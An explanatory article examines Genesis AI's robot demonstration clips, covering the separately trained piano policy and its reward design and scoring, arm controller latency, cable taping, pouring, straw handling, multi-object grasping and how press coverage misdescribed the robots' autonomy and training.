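Genesis AI's technical post says the company included the piano to test the control system, the software between a model and the motors, "and for fun". The company trained a separate policy for the piano by reinforcement learning in simulation, the trial-and-error method OpenAI used for its cube-solving hand, and guided the training with human demonstrations. This policy shares no weights with the model used in the other clips, including the omelette clip.

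Readers could easily miss that the piano playing used a separate policy. The post mentions this in brackets above the clips and again beside the piano videos, but its opening paragraph includes the piano among the tasks that the system performs "using the same model". Genesis AI's press release leaves out the separate policy and lists the piano as further proof of what GENE-26.5 can do. The Robot Report repeated that list. RoboHorizon's *Genesis AI's New Robot Brain Cooks, Plays Piano With One Model* (2026) went further and described all the tasks as "reportedly using the exact same AI model with no retraining". That is wrong about the piano, and also about the retraining, since engineers had fine-tuned the shared model for the tasks in the other clips.

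Genesis AI does not explain why it used a different method here, but there are good reasons to. Controlling a robot's fingers remotely at the speed of piano music is often impossible (Xie, Qi and Sadigh, 2026, *HandelBot*), so recordings of the robot playing are hard to get. Success is also unusually easy for a computer to check, because it only has to test whether the right key is down at the right moment. There is no similarly simple formula for how well a tomato has been diced.

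### From a music file to finger movements

Genesis AI writes that its simulated piano came from "prior work" but does not name it. The source is most likely the free software for training simulated hands released with *RoboPianist* (Zakka, Wu and colleagues, 2023), because most later research on learned piano playing builds on it. The steps below follow RoboPianist and may differ from the company's version.

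Training starts with a MIDI file, a digital format that records when each note starts and stops. The software divides the piece into 50-millisecond steps. For each step, it writes a row of 88 numbers, one per piano key, with a 1 if the key should be down and a 0 if it should be up. The resulting grid is called a piano roll.

Two simulated hands then play a simulated keyboard. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the positions of the hands and keys and the next few rows of the piano roll, so that the hands can start moving before a note is due. The policy outputs 44 target joint positions and one number that controls the sustain pedal. At first the movements are more or less random, and the software scores each result.

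Most of the score depends on the keys. If *G* is the set of keys that should be down, the reward at each step is

$$r_{key} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G}\rho_k \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no wrong key sounds}]$$

Here *ρₖ* rises smoothly from about 0 for an untouched key to 1 for a fully pressed one. The second term is worth a half if no wrong key sounds, and nothing otherwise. For a chord of three notes, this gives:

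| What the hands do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Press all three keys and no others | 1.00 |
| Press two of the three and no others | 0.83 |
| Press all three and one wrong key | 0.50 |
| Press all three and five wrong keys | 0.50 |
| Press nothing | 0.50 |

The penalty for five wrong keys is the same as for one. Zakka and colleagues found this essential, because when each wrong key added to the penalty, the policy learned to hover above the keyboard and play nothing.

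Even with this reward, random movements hit the right keys too rarely for the policy to learn from them. Zakka and colleagues therefore added a reward for moving the correct finger towards its key, using human experts' annotations of which finger should play each note. Without these annotations, the policy made no real progress. The researchers also added a small penalty for wasted energy, which discouraged jerky movements.

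Fingering notes may be all that Genesis AI means by guidance from human demonstrations. It may also have rewarded the policy for moving like a pianist, as Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Robotic Pianist*, did at Zhejiang University. They used software to find 21 points on each hand in YouTube videos of pianists, joined the points with lines, and did the same for the robot's hand. The policy earned more reward when the total difference between the two sets of lines was small:

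$$d = \sum_i \left\| e_i^{\,human} - e_i^{\,robot} \right\|$$

Each *e* is the length and direction of one line, scaled for the different sizes of the hands. The lines along the fingertips counted five times as much as those across the palm, because they are short and determine how the finger meets the key. Without this reward, the policy moved the wrist to reach the next notes when a pianist would tuck the thumb under the fingers. It also curled the fingers tightly and missed some keys.

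A robot can also learn to play without human guidance. In *Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the software works out at every step which fingers can reach the required keys with the least total movement. The policy performed as well as it did with human fingering but used 3% more computing time. This method helps when a robot's hand has fewer fingers than a person's or an awkwardly placed thumb.

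### How researchers score the playing

Zakka and colleagues judge a performance by precision, the share of pressed keys that were correct, and recall, the share of required keys that the robot pressed. The F1 score combines the two. With *TP* correct presses, *FP* wrong ones and *FN* missed ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

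If a robot playing a 100-note piece hits 90 of the notes, misses ten and adds 20 wrong ones, its precision is 90 out of 110, or 82%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 score is 0.86. The audience would hear 30 mistakes, even though the score looks respectable.

RoboPianist averaged 0.79 on 12 test pieces. A conventional planner, which used the physics simulator to search for good movements, averaged 0.43, even though Zakka and colleagues slowed the simulation to a tenth of normal speed to give the planner more time to search. Each piece took five million steps of practice, or about 69 hours of playing at 20 steps a second, though a computer can simulate this much faster.

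RoboPianist's scoring method is less reliable for fast music because it compares key positions at each step and does not count separate notes. A robot that held one key down through four quick repetitions of a note would keep most of its marks, though a listener would hear a single long note. Kim, Choi and Im (2026), in *CANTABILE*, retrained RoboPianist on 51 pieces, and it scored 0.78 for key positions but only 0.50 for starting each note in the correct 50 ms step. The second measure is strict, since a note that starts one step late counts as wrong, but it is closer to what people mean by playing in time.

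The policies were also specialists. As Zakka and colleagues trained a single policy on more pieces, its score on Beethoven's *Für Elise* fell from about 0.7 to almost zero at 16 pieces. Chen and colleagues later avoided this problem by training more than 2,000 specialist policies, then training one policy on recordings of their playing. The combined policy could play nearly a thousand pieces in simulation. It used flow matching, a method of turning noise into movement that Genesis AI also uses in its main model, so a general model could in principle learn the piano too.

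### From simulated hands to real ones

RoboPianist existed only in simulation. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (March 2025), Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues presented what they describe as the first learned piano policy on a real robot. Their robot had one large hand with four fingers. They did not use the thumb because it could not reliably reach the keys, and they replaced the original fingertips because they were wider than a piano key.

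They also had to correct the simulator. They ran movements on the real robot, adjusted the simulation until it behaved the same way, trained a policy in it, and repeated the process. A simulated finger pushing sideways could slip and sound the neighbouring key, which did not happen on the real keyboard, so the researchers put thin virtual fences between the white keys. The fences did not change the policies' scores in simulation, but on the real piano the score rose from 0.84 to 0.88.

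Xie and colleagues had much more trouble with two hands. When they ran a simulation-trained policy directly on the robot and let it react to the real sensors, it scored between 0.05 and 0.29 on five short pieces. The robot's fingers overshot the keys or pressed so hard that they got stuck. The robot did better when it replayed the best movements from simulation without reacting to anything, probably because reacting to one unexpected position led to another.

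The robot then practised. Each time it played the piece, the keyboard recorded which keys had been pressed, and a program shifted any finger that had hit the wrong key to the left or right. After a few rounds, a second policy learned small corrections by reinforcement learning on the real piano. The final score averaged 1.8 times that of the replayed movements and reached 0.81 on *Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star*. Practice with the second policy took half an hour for 16-second pieces and an hour for pieces about twice as long.

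| Project | Hands | Music | F1 on a real piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeulner and colleagues, March 2025 | One, using three fingers | Four simple tunes and a scale | 0.82–0.92 |
| Xie and colleagues, March 2026 | Two, using three fingers each | Five short pieces with simplified fingering | 0.81 on the one piece with a published figure in numbers |
| Genesis AI, May 2026 | Two | Two excerpts | Not published |
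| Liang and colleagues, September 2026 | One, using all five fingers | Pieces from Grade 1 to Grade 7 | 0.80–0.95 |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the music differs and the Zhejiang team counted notes while the others counted key positions, but they give some idea of how hard the Genesis AI demonstration was. Two months before the demonstration, Xie and colleagues presented what they believed was the first learned system to play a real piano with two hands, and tested it only on short, relatively simple pieces.

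USC Viterbi's *A Robot Hand That Taught Itself to Play Piano* (2026) describes a project from the same month as the Genesis AI videos. A hand with four tendon-driven fingers learned by ear to play a four-note melody with changes in loudness. The music was far simpler than in the Genesis AI videos, but the robot learned it without being given a piano roll.

The Zhejiang robot's policy played a simulated piano while the physical hand copied the movements, so the robot did not react to the real piano. Xie and colleagues tried the same arrangement on their robot and scored only 0.09 to 0.40. The two projects differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one plausible reason is that the Zhejiang hardware followed its commands more closely, since copying works only if the real hand ends up where the simulated one did.

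Genesis AI's demonstration relies on the same reasoning. A policy that learned in simulation, where the arms move almost exactly as commanded, will hit the wrong keys on a real robot whose arms arrive late or in the wrong place. A good performance on the real piano therefore suggests accurate control. The evidence is weaker if the robot also practised on the real piano, as Xie's did, because practice can compensate for poor control. Genesis AI does not say whether its robot practised this way.

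### Between the policy and the motors

A policy outputs target positions, and several layers of software and electronics have to turn them into movement. RoboPianist has one such layer, a controller. The policy sets new targets 20 times a second, and the controller compares them with the actual joint positions 500 times a second, or 25 times per target, and adjusts the force accordingly.

A real robot has more layers. Genesis AI describes software that processes the model's output, controllers that correct each joint's error, and electronics that regulate the current in the motor coils. Each layer can increase the delay between a command and the arm's response, as well as the tracking error, which is the distance between where the arm should be at a given moment and where it is.

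The company had bought its arms from a supplier and replaced the controller that came with them. Its own version uses impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to a moving target:

$$F = K(x^* - x) + D(v^* - v)$$

The force *F* depends on how far the arm's position *x* and velocity *v* are from their targets, *x\** and *v\**. *K* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and *D* is the strength of the damper, which keeps the arm from bouncing.

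This arrangement can itself cause a delay if the software sends only positions and leaves the target velocity at zero, because the damper then resists even the intended movement. An arm moving at a steady speed *v* trails its target by *Dv/K*, a delay of *D/K*. With a stiffness *K* of 1,000 newtons per metre and damping *D* of 80 newton-seconds per metre, the delay is 80 ms. Genesis AI's controller accepts target velocities as well as positions, which can remove this delay. The company does not say whether the supplier's controller had the problem, so the improvement may have had another cause.

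Genesis AI also changed the computer system. The controller runs at 500 Hz, or once every 2 ms. Both arms share one network with synchronised clocks, and the control program has its own processor cores so that other software can't interrupt it. Genesis AI made these changes mainly for its other tasks, because recordings of people don't contain a robot's delays, so a model trained on them can't learn to allow for those delays.

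### What the arm tests measured

Genesis AI published two comparisons of its new controller with the supplier's. In the first, an arm traced a circle 15 cm in diameter in four seconds. The average tracking error was about 20 mm with the supplier's controller and about 2 mm with the new one. In the second, a single joint swung back and forth in a smooth wave. The delay fell from about 80 ms to 9 ms, and to about 3 ms after engineers tuned the new controller's settings. At 500 corrections a second, 3 ms is one and a half cycles, so reducing the delay much further would require a faster controller.

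The circle is 47 cm around, so the arm moves at about 0.12 metres per second. Multiplying speed by delay gives how far the arm trails its target. The last column shows the same calculation for an arm moving at one metre per second.

| Delay | Lag on the circle | Lag at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 9.4 mm | 80 mm |
| 9 ms | 1.1 mm | 9 mm |
| 3 ms | 0.4 mm | 3 mm |

If the delays were the same in both tests, an 80 ms delay would by itself have put the arm about 9 mm behind. The old controller's error was twice that, so the arm must also have strayed for other reasons, such as friction or a spring too soft to hold it on course. With the new controller, about 1 mm of the remaining 2 mm could be delay. (This assumes that the company compared the arm with where it should have been at each moment. If it measured the distance to the nearest point on the circle, an arm that was late but on the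 line would show no error at all.)

The improvement matters on a keyboard because a white piano key is about 23.5 mm wide. A 20 mm error can put a finger on the neighbouring key, while a 2 mm error usually leaves it on the right one, although the gaps between black keys are tighter.

Delay can make the robot hit the wrong keys when the arms lag more than the fingers. If an arm moving a hand to the right at half a metre per second lags by 80 ms while the fingers respond at once, a finger comes down at the right time but 4 cm too far to the left, nearly two white keys away. If every part of the robot responded exactly 80 ms late, the music would start 80 ms late but otherwise sound the same. Delay also harms a policy that reacts to its sensors, because each correction takes effect after the situation has changed.

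Some piano music requires much faster arm movements than tracing this circle. At 130 beats a minute with four notes to a beat, a new note arrives every 115 ms. To jump an octave in that time, the hand must move about 16.5 cm at an average of 1.4 metres per second, twelve times the speed in the circle test. At that speed, even a 9 ms delay would leave the hand about 13 mm short. Liang and colleagues write that their robot arm's typical top speed, one metre per second, was too slow for the quick octave jumps in Liszt's *La Campanella*. Genesis AI has not published a tracking error for fast movements.

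The company also hasn't said how carefully its engineers adjusted the supplier's controller before the comparison. They used the default version, and robot makers often choose gentle default settings for safety. The tests are good evidence that the arms improved, but weaker evidence that the original controller couldn't have performed better with more adjustment.

The bigger gap is that both tests concern only the arms. At the piano, the arms mostly carry the hands to the right part of the keyboard, and the fingers strike the keys. The hands have their own motors, and Genesis AI has published no delay, tracking error or top speed for them. The Zhejiang team did give such figures for its hand. Its joints turn at more than 1,000 degrees per second, and each finger can strike a key ten times a second, compared with a human limit that the team puts at about four.

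If the notes in the example above were all on the same key, one finger would have to strike it 8.7 times a second, about twice as fast as they estimate a person can. A pianist would alternate between three fingers, so that each struck the key about three times a second. A robot could do the same or use one very fast finger, and the two methods would test its hardware in quite different ways.

### Two excerpts, 130 beats and one hour

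The clips feature two pieces, *Ferris Wheel* and *Rush E*. *Rush E* is popular online and known for its extreme difficulty, and its original version includes passages with more notes than ten fingers can play. The difficulty of the performance therefore depends heavily on the passage and arrangement, but Genesis AI gives no details of either. In its press release, the company mentions only one "ultra-fast, highly complex composition".

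According to Notebookcheck, the robot played at around 130 keystrokes a minute. That is about two notes a second, which is too slow for very fast music. The figure makes sense as a tempo of 130 beats a minute, since each beat can contain several notes or chords. At four single notes to a beat, the robot would play 520 keystrokes a minute.

Notebookcheck also reports that the fingers moved somewhat faster at the piano than in the other tasks, where the robot worked at 60 to 70% of human speed. A separate piano policy explains this. It learned by trial and error and could move as fast as the simulated hands allowed, while the main model learned from recordings and handled objects that could slip or break. Piano keys are easier to work with because they stay in place and the robot has nothing to drop.

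Notebookcheck, citing the company's interview with Business Insider, reports that the robot could learn a new piece in about an hour. Outlook Business' *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?* attributes the claim to Zhou, the chief executive, and adds that the training combined human and robot data. Neither outlet explains what the hour covers. It could be computing time, in which case the simulation would have to run about 70 times faster than real time to fit in a training run as long as RoboPianist's. That is realistic because a computer can run many simulated pianos at once. Zeulner and colleagues took about three hours and 20 minutes per song, on a smaller task with a different set-up.

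The mention of robot data could also mean that the robot practised on the real piano, which took Xie's robot up to an hour, or Zhou may have been describing the length of the recordings. All three readings fit the quoted hour. Finding demonstrations, preparing the music file and checking the result quite possibly took longer than the training.

### Playing "at a human level"

Genesis AI claims in its press release that the robot plays "at a human level", but it has published no measurements of note accuracy, timing or loudness for either excerpt, and no listening test results. These would have been fairly easy to obtain. A digital piano sends data on every key press to a computer, and the other teams with real robots used this data to score their robots' playing.

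Accuracy alone would not show that a robot plays the piano at a human level. The Zhejiang researchers found that human pianists got lower F1 scores than their robot, because people do not keep a perfectly steady tempo and the score counts their deviations as errors, even though many are deliberate. A player piano can also strike the right keys at the right times, without hands, but that does not make it a human-level pianist.

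Loudness is a better test of musical playing, and robots have done much worse at it. A piano sounds louder when the key goes down faster. Zakka and colleagues left key speed out of RoboPianist's reward, so its policy was not rewarded for playing softly. When Kim and colleagues counted a note as correct only if its pitch, timing and loudness were all correct, RoboPianist's score dropped to 0.06. Adding loudness to the reward raised the score to 0.34. Their standard was demanding, since it allowed a difference of eight units on MIDI's scale of 1 to 127, while professional pianists playing the same piece differed by almost 11 on average. If Genesis AI used RoboPianist's reward unchanged, its policy never learned to control loudness either.

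Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the human-level claim directly. They rewarded their policy for playing at the right loudness, then asked 125 people to rank four recordings of an excerpt from *Für Elise*, two by people and two by robots. The 24 trained pianists ranked both human recordings clearly above both robots. The rankings from the 37 untrained listeners showed no significant difference between the better robot and the people. A modest preference could easily go undetected in a group of that size, so this result does not show that the robot played as well as the people. The robot matched the intended loudness level for only half the notes.

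So a robot can sound human to a casual listener and still sound clearly worse to a pianist. The Genesis AI clips are even harder to judge by ear, because very fast music leaves less room for expression and makes wrong notes harder to pick out. At most, they support a claim about speed and coordination in two chosen excerpts. The company describes them in similar terms in its technical post, where it calls the piano a "stress test" of the control system.

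A human pianist can also open an unfamiliar score and start playing. Chen and colleagues tested their policy for a thousand pieces on 100 songs it had not been trained on, and it averaged an F1 score of 0.55. If the robot presses as many wrong keys as it misses correct ones, that score means it misses almost half the notes and almost half of its key presses are wrong. Genesis AI says its robot needed an hour of training for a new piece, and the company has not shown that the robot can sight-read.

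## Wiring cables, making a smoothie and sorting objects

The remaining four clips use the shared model again. In them the robot tapes cables together, makes a smoothie, turns a straw around in its fingers and sorts objects into bins. Genesis AI's technical post describes each clip in two sentences and gives no success rates or timings, so most of the numbers below come from other people's research.

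### Why people still make wire harnesses by hand

A wire harness is the bundle of wiring that carries power and signals around a car. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Vision Applications in Robotized Wire Harness* (2023) describes it as a tree-like structure of wires, terminals, connectors, clamps and wrapping, and reports that some harnesses weigh about 40 kg. Malvido Fresnillo reports in *Perception and planning for dual-arm robotic manipulation of multi-deformable linear objects* (2025) that a modern car has more than 1,000 wires and that people do about 90% of the assembly by hand.

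Machines already do much of the early work on wire harnesses, such as cutting wires and crimping metal terminals onto their ends, but they struggle to assemble the wires. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?* describes a project in which Nissan and the University of Tennessee had a robot repeatedly push a 1.6 mm terminal into a 1.8 mm opening. The job gets much harder as other wires fill the connector. Variety is another obstacle. Volkswagen counts more than 1,000 variants in a single connector system, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*.

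Genesis AI calls wire harnessing "a holy grail task in the automotive industry", but its robot does only part of the job. The company mentions only bundling, hanging and taping, not terminals, connectors or branches. Taping alone takes 25 to 30% of assembly time, according to tesa, which sells the tape.

### Bundling, hanging and taping

To make a bundle, the robot has to gather the loose cables side by side. If it picks up a cable by the middle, the ends droop and can catch on other cables. One hand can hold the bundle while the other slides along it and pulls in stray cables.

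The stands then hold the bundle off the table, which frees both hands and leaves room for the tape to pass underneath.

The robot next has to stick down the free end of the tape and carry the roll around the bundle. One hand can't go all the way round, because the forearm would run into the cables. At least once per turn, the robot has to pass the roll to the other hand, or let go and take hold again from the other side. If the tape is 19 mm wide and each turn covers half of the one before, wrapping 20 cm of cable takes about 21 turns. Taping a single spot might take three. Genesis AI doesn't say which kind of wrap its robot made, how many cables it bundled, or how it cut the tape.

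The tape also pulls on the bundle. In *TAPESIM*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Genesis AI, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a force of 2.5 newtons when peeling 19 mm tape off a table. If tape comes off its roll with a similar force, each pull is about equal to the weight of 250 grams, which could easily drag a light bundle off its stands. But too little tension leaves the cables loose inside the wrap.

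For comparison, *Cobot Reduces Cycle Time, Enhances Ergonomics* (Vidoni, 2026) describes a taping job at Elvez, a Slovenian manufacturer. A worker places three groups of wires in a holder and tapes them at seven spots in 40 seconds. In a laboratory test, a person loaded the wires while a robot arm did the taping, and the time fell to 35 seconds. The Elvez line makes about 900,000 harnesses a year, so a robot that spoiled one in a hundred would spoil 9,000 a year. Genesis AI has published no comparable time or failure rate.

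### Why cables and tape are hard to predict

Three numbers describe a rigid object's position, and three more describe its orientation. A cable can bend at any point along its length, so no fixed set of numbers describes it completely, as Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues explain in *WireCraft* (2026). Simulators therefore approximate the cable's shape. In *CableVLA* (2026), Teng, Feng and colleagues modelled a cable as 77 short rigid pieces connected by ball joints. Each joint can turn in three directions, so even this simplified cable needs more than 200 numbers.

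A robot can see only part of that shape because its hand covers some of the cable. Several cables together are harder to handle because they tangle and hide one another. Pulling one end can also move the other end or tighten a loop between them. Aaron Hall, a Nissan engineer, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that a wire is "unpredictable and almost uncontrollable" unless you hold all of it.

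Tape also bends, and it sticks to soft robot fingertips or to itself as readily as to a cable. According to *Towards Autonomous Tape Handling for Robotic Wound Redressing* (2025), a robot peeling tape has to control the angle, speed and force of the pull.

Luo and colleagues built a simulator to deal with this. It treats most of the roll as one solid block and lets the tape bend only near the point where it unwinds and along the released strip. They compared its predictions with 100 real peeling attempts. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to successes and failures, was 73 to 76%, while a model that simulated every layer of the roll scored 50%, no better than guessing. Genesis AI had said in its May press release that robots perform similarly in its simulator and in the real world, but four months later its researchers could show only a moderate match for tape.

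In the same study, the researchers describe their robot as having Marvin arms and Wuji hands, both commercial products. They don't say whether it is the robot in the May videos, but their description makes it a little more likely that the hands in those videos were bought.

### How well other robots handle cables

In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to thread a rope through clips. The real robot took about 87 seconds for three clips, compared with roughly 200 for an earlier system that had learned from thousands of demonstrations and succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts. The *SILO* robot had one advantage because the researchers gave it the positions of the clips. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) covers a narrower job, locking a ribbon cable into its plastic housing.

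| Project | Task on a real robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Thread a rope through one clip | 24 of 24 |
| | Through two clips | 22 of 24 |
| | Through three clips | 18 of 24 |
| | Thread a thick HDMI cable through three clips | 14 of 24 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Plug in a connector | 80% of 20 |
| | Put a wire in one clip | 65% of 20 |
| | Lay a wire in a straight channel | 90% of 20 |
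| Teng and colleagues | Route a cable around posts | 4 of 10 |
| *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System* | Lock a ribbon cable into its housing | 67 of 80 |

Teng and colleagues' model succeeded in 84.9% of 345 simulated trials, but in only 4 of 10 trials on the real robot, where it received no further training. Touch and force sensing helped a lot in simulation. When the researchers turned the camera by a few degrees, the full model succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, and the version without touch and force sensing succeeded in 3.

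None of these robots taped a bundle, so the Genesis AI clip shows something they did not attempt. But a video of one good insertion by Zhu and colleagues' robot would look excellent whether it showed the version that succeeded 80% of the time or an earlier one, trained only on real demonstrations, that succeeded 15% of the time.

Carmakers could also redesign the harness instead of using a more dexterous robot. Ingo Busche of Audi put automation at no more than about 10% in large parts of today's production. A demonstrator reached around 90% after engineers designed the harness and the machines together, with connectors that a machine could reach and wires that followed more predictable routes. This weakens the case for using humanlike robot hands to make harnesses for new car models, though the case is stronger for existing harnesses, which still have to be made in their current form.

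### Solid, soft and liquid ingredients

The press release lists the stages of making the smoothie as "ingredient handling, pouring, blending and mid-air serving". Neither the press release nor the technical post names the ingredients.

The robot has to handle hard objects, soft fruit and liquids differently. A hard object keeps its shape, so the robot can grip it with more force than necessary. A grip tight enough to stop soft fruit slipping may crush it. The robot can control a liquid only through its container.

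Pouring is harder than it looks because the right angle keeps changing. For a straight-sided jug that is at least half full, liquid reaches the rim at an angle θ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{2(H-h)}{D}$$

where *H* is the height of the jug, *D* its width and *h* the depth of the liquid when the jug stands upright. A jug 20 cm tall and 10 cm wide starts to pour at about 22 degrees when the liquid is 18 cm deep, but at 63 degrees when it is half full. If the robot tilts the jug to a fixed angle, the flow soon stops. If it tilts too fast, the drink overshoots the glass. A thick smoothie also clings to the jug and then slides out in a lump.

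"Mid-air serving" probably means that one hand holds the glass while the other pours. Adding 300 ml of smoothie increases the glass's weight by about 3 newtons. At the arm stiffness used in the piano example, 1,000 newtons per metre, the glass would sink 3 mm unless the controller allowed for the load. The fingers also have to grip harder as the glass fills.

Genesis AI has not said how much of the task the robot worked out from its instructions. A person or a program might have given it one instruction for the whole drink, or a new one for each step, as in the Rubik's Cube demonstration. Step-by-step instructions would make the task much easier, because the robot wouldn't have to keep track of the recipe. The company also hasn't published the number of steps, how long they took, how often the drink spilled, or whether the robot can make a second recipe.

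### A clear wrapper and a very light straw

Genesis AI calls the straw in the follow-up clip and its thin plastic cover "extremely fragile and translucent".

Clear film shows up on camera mainly as reflections, which move when the film or the camera moves. Many depth cameras measure distance by finding the same point in two images, but a clear wrapper has few points to match, so the camera may instead measure the distance to the straw or the table behind it. The film also lies so close to the straw that a small error puts the fingers on the wrong one.

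The wrapped straw is also awkward to grip because the wrapper wrinkles and slides when a finger pushes it. The robot has to pinch it instead, which can dent the straw inside. In *The Language of Deformation*, Cuiral-Zueco, Hardman and colleagues (2026) explain that a robot needs to know which kind of failure is coming, because an object that has squashed permanently will slip unless the fingers keep pressing, while one that is about to buckle needs a lighter grip. In their tests, a touch sensor inside a robot finger detected a filament buckling from a force change of only about 0.2 newtons. A common wrist force sensor has noise of about 0.1 newtons and would have trouble detecting such a small change. The researchers recorded these events but did not yet use them to control a robot.

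To turn the straw, the robot might pinch it near the middle between its thumb and index finger and push one side with another finger, so that the straw swings around the pinch like a propeller. If the pushing finger touches the straw 3 cm from the pinch and can travel about 3 cm, one push turns the straw by roughly 57 degrees. Half a turn therefore takes slightly more than three full pushes, and other fingers have to hold the straw in place each time the pushing finger moves back.

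The robot has to pinch the straw loosely enough for it to swing but firmly enough not to drop it. It can't use the straw's weight to judge its grip, because a plastic straw weighs about half a gram, or 0.005 newtons, which is a twentieth of the wrist sensor's noise. The robot could avoid the problem by passing the straw to its other hand, so the flip mainly demonstrates finger control.

The company's description doesn't make clear whether the robot tore open a sealed wrapper or only pulled off a loose one. It also doesn't include how many straws were dropped or wrappers torn, how long the flip took, or whether the robot can handle paper wrappers or other straws.

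### Four objects in one hand

Genesis AI doesn't name the four types of grasp its robot uses to hold four objects in one hand. The robot could, for example, press the first object into the palm with the ring and little fingers, trap the second under the middle finger, squeeze the third between the sides of two fingers and pinch the last with the thumb and index finger. Pinching last makes sense because each object takes some fingers out of use.

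Letting go is just as delicate, because the robot has to open the fingers around one object while keeping the others closed, and drop each object into the right bin. By then, its fingers block much of the cameras' view of what it is holding. If the robot always picks up the same objects in the same order, it could sort them by repeating a fixed release order, without recognising any of them. Swapping two objects before the start would show whether it is doing this.

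Genesis AI presents the task as a demonstration of efficiency compared with grippers. A two-finger gripper that carries one object at a time needs four round trips to the bins, and the hand needs one. Let *T* be the time to cross between the objects and the bins, *m* the time for a short move between neighbouring objects or neighbouring bins, *g* the time for an ordinary grasp, *r* the time for a release, and *e* the extra time the hand needs for each grasp. Then

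$$t_{gripper} = 8T + 4g + 4r, \qquad t_{hand} = 2T + 6m + 4(g+e) + 4r$$

and the hand loses its advantage when

$$e = 1.5\,(T - m)$$

The table assumes half a second for a short move, one second for a grasp and half a second for a release.

| Crossing time | Gripper | Hand, with no extra grasping time | Extra time per grasp that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| 1.5 s | 18 s | 12 s | 1.5 s |
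| 3 s | 30 s | 15 s | 3.75 s |

So the hand saves a lot of time when the bins are far away and none when they are right beside the objects. Drops reduce the saving. In the middle row, going back for a dropped object takes 4.5 seconds, so the six-second saving makes up for one drop per load but not two. A two-armed robot could also carry an object in a gripper on each arm, which would halve the number of trips needed with grippers.

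Genesis AI has not published how long the hand takes to sort the objects, how long a gripper takes to sort the same ones, or how often the hand drops something. It also hasn't said how many different sets of objects the robot can hold, which matters because four items that fit neatly in one hand are easier to hold than whatever arrives on a conveyor belt.

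## How autonomous and how fast the robots were

According to the caption "Autonomous 1x speed", nobody steered the robot and nobody sped up the video. Viewers and reporters have read much more into it, so the table separates the questions that people often confuse.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Was a person steering? | No | Stated by the company, with no known outside confirmation |
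| Was the video sped up? | No | Stated by the company, and viewers can partly check it |
| Had engineers trained the robot on the task? | Yes | Stated by the company, contradicted by some press coverage |
| Did other software plan the steps? | Yes for the Rubik's Cube, unknown for the rest | Stated for the cube only |
| Did one set of weights run everything? | Everything except the piano | Stated in the technical post, though the press release leaves out the exception |
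| Did people prepare the scene and objects? | Unknown | The company calls the kitchen "unsimplified" but gives no details |
| Were the clips uncut? | Unknown | No statement |

### Who or what was in control

Genesis AI has consistently said that the robots were autonomous. Zhou repeated the claim in his own posts, according to RoboHorizon. In the talk on Dailymotion, given on 17 June, the day after the company launched its Eno robot, the speaker played the clips, including the piano, and called all of it "completely autonomous".

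Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advised viewers in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* to be very doubtful of any demonstration unless its makers explicitly state that the robot is completely autonomous. Genesis AI does state this. Its statement is some evidence of autonomy, because a company has more to lose by making a false claim than by making none, but it is still only the company's word.

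The label would also be true if someone had laid out the ingredients, started the robot and stood by with an emergency stop. It is less clear whether the label allows for step-by-step instructions. As with the smoothie, Genesis AI does not say whether the model received one instruction for the whole omelette or a new one for each step. A person typing "now pick up the whisk" would be deciding what the robot did next, even though they would not be steering its hands. That would fall short of autonomy by Rivière and Denain's definition, which requires the robot to make its own decisions.

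According to eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026), the company said its GENE model handles both planning and movement for Eno. Eno is a later product, so this doesn't establish who or what planned the steps for making the omelette in May.

The playback speed is easier to check, because things fall at a known rate. An object dropped from a height *h* lands after

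$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The contents of an egg falling 10 cm into a bowl take about 0.14 seconds, or roughly four frames of a video filmed at 30 frames per second. If someone had doubled the speed, the fall would take only two. The test would miss a video sped up by 10%, which changes the fall by less than half a frame, but it would catch the kind of speeding-up that is common in robot videos.

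### Autonomy is not generality

Outlook Business reported that the robots are "still not fully autonomous" and that engineers have to train them for each task. They do need this training, but that limits their generality, meaning how many different jobs they can do without more training. It doesn't show that they lack autonomy, which depends on who controls them while they work.

The Genesis AI robots worked alone, on jobs they had been prepared for. A machine can be autonomous without being general, like a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle alone but can't do anything else. The 1X robot that cooked a steak was closer to the reverse. It needed an employee to steer it, but the employee could have steered it through many other jobs without training it first.

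Genesis AI uses "autonomous" to mean that nobody steers the robot while it works, so a reader of Outlook Business could easily take the phrase "not fully autonomous" to mean that someone had been steering. The phrase would be defensible if it meant that a robot still needs engineers before it can take on a new job.

RoboHorizon's claim of "no retraining" is the opposite mistake. Engineers used the same network for the omelette and the pipetting, but they had already fine-tuned it for both. RoboHorizon also quotes Zhou saying that the team had "been cooking for a year", a pun that suggests the demonstrations took preparation.

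Engineers had trained the robots for every task in the clips. According to outlets that drew on his Business Insider interview, Zhou acknowledged that the demonstrations were not zero-shot. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand* applies this to all the demonstrations, while eWeek understates it by writing that "some" of them involved training.

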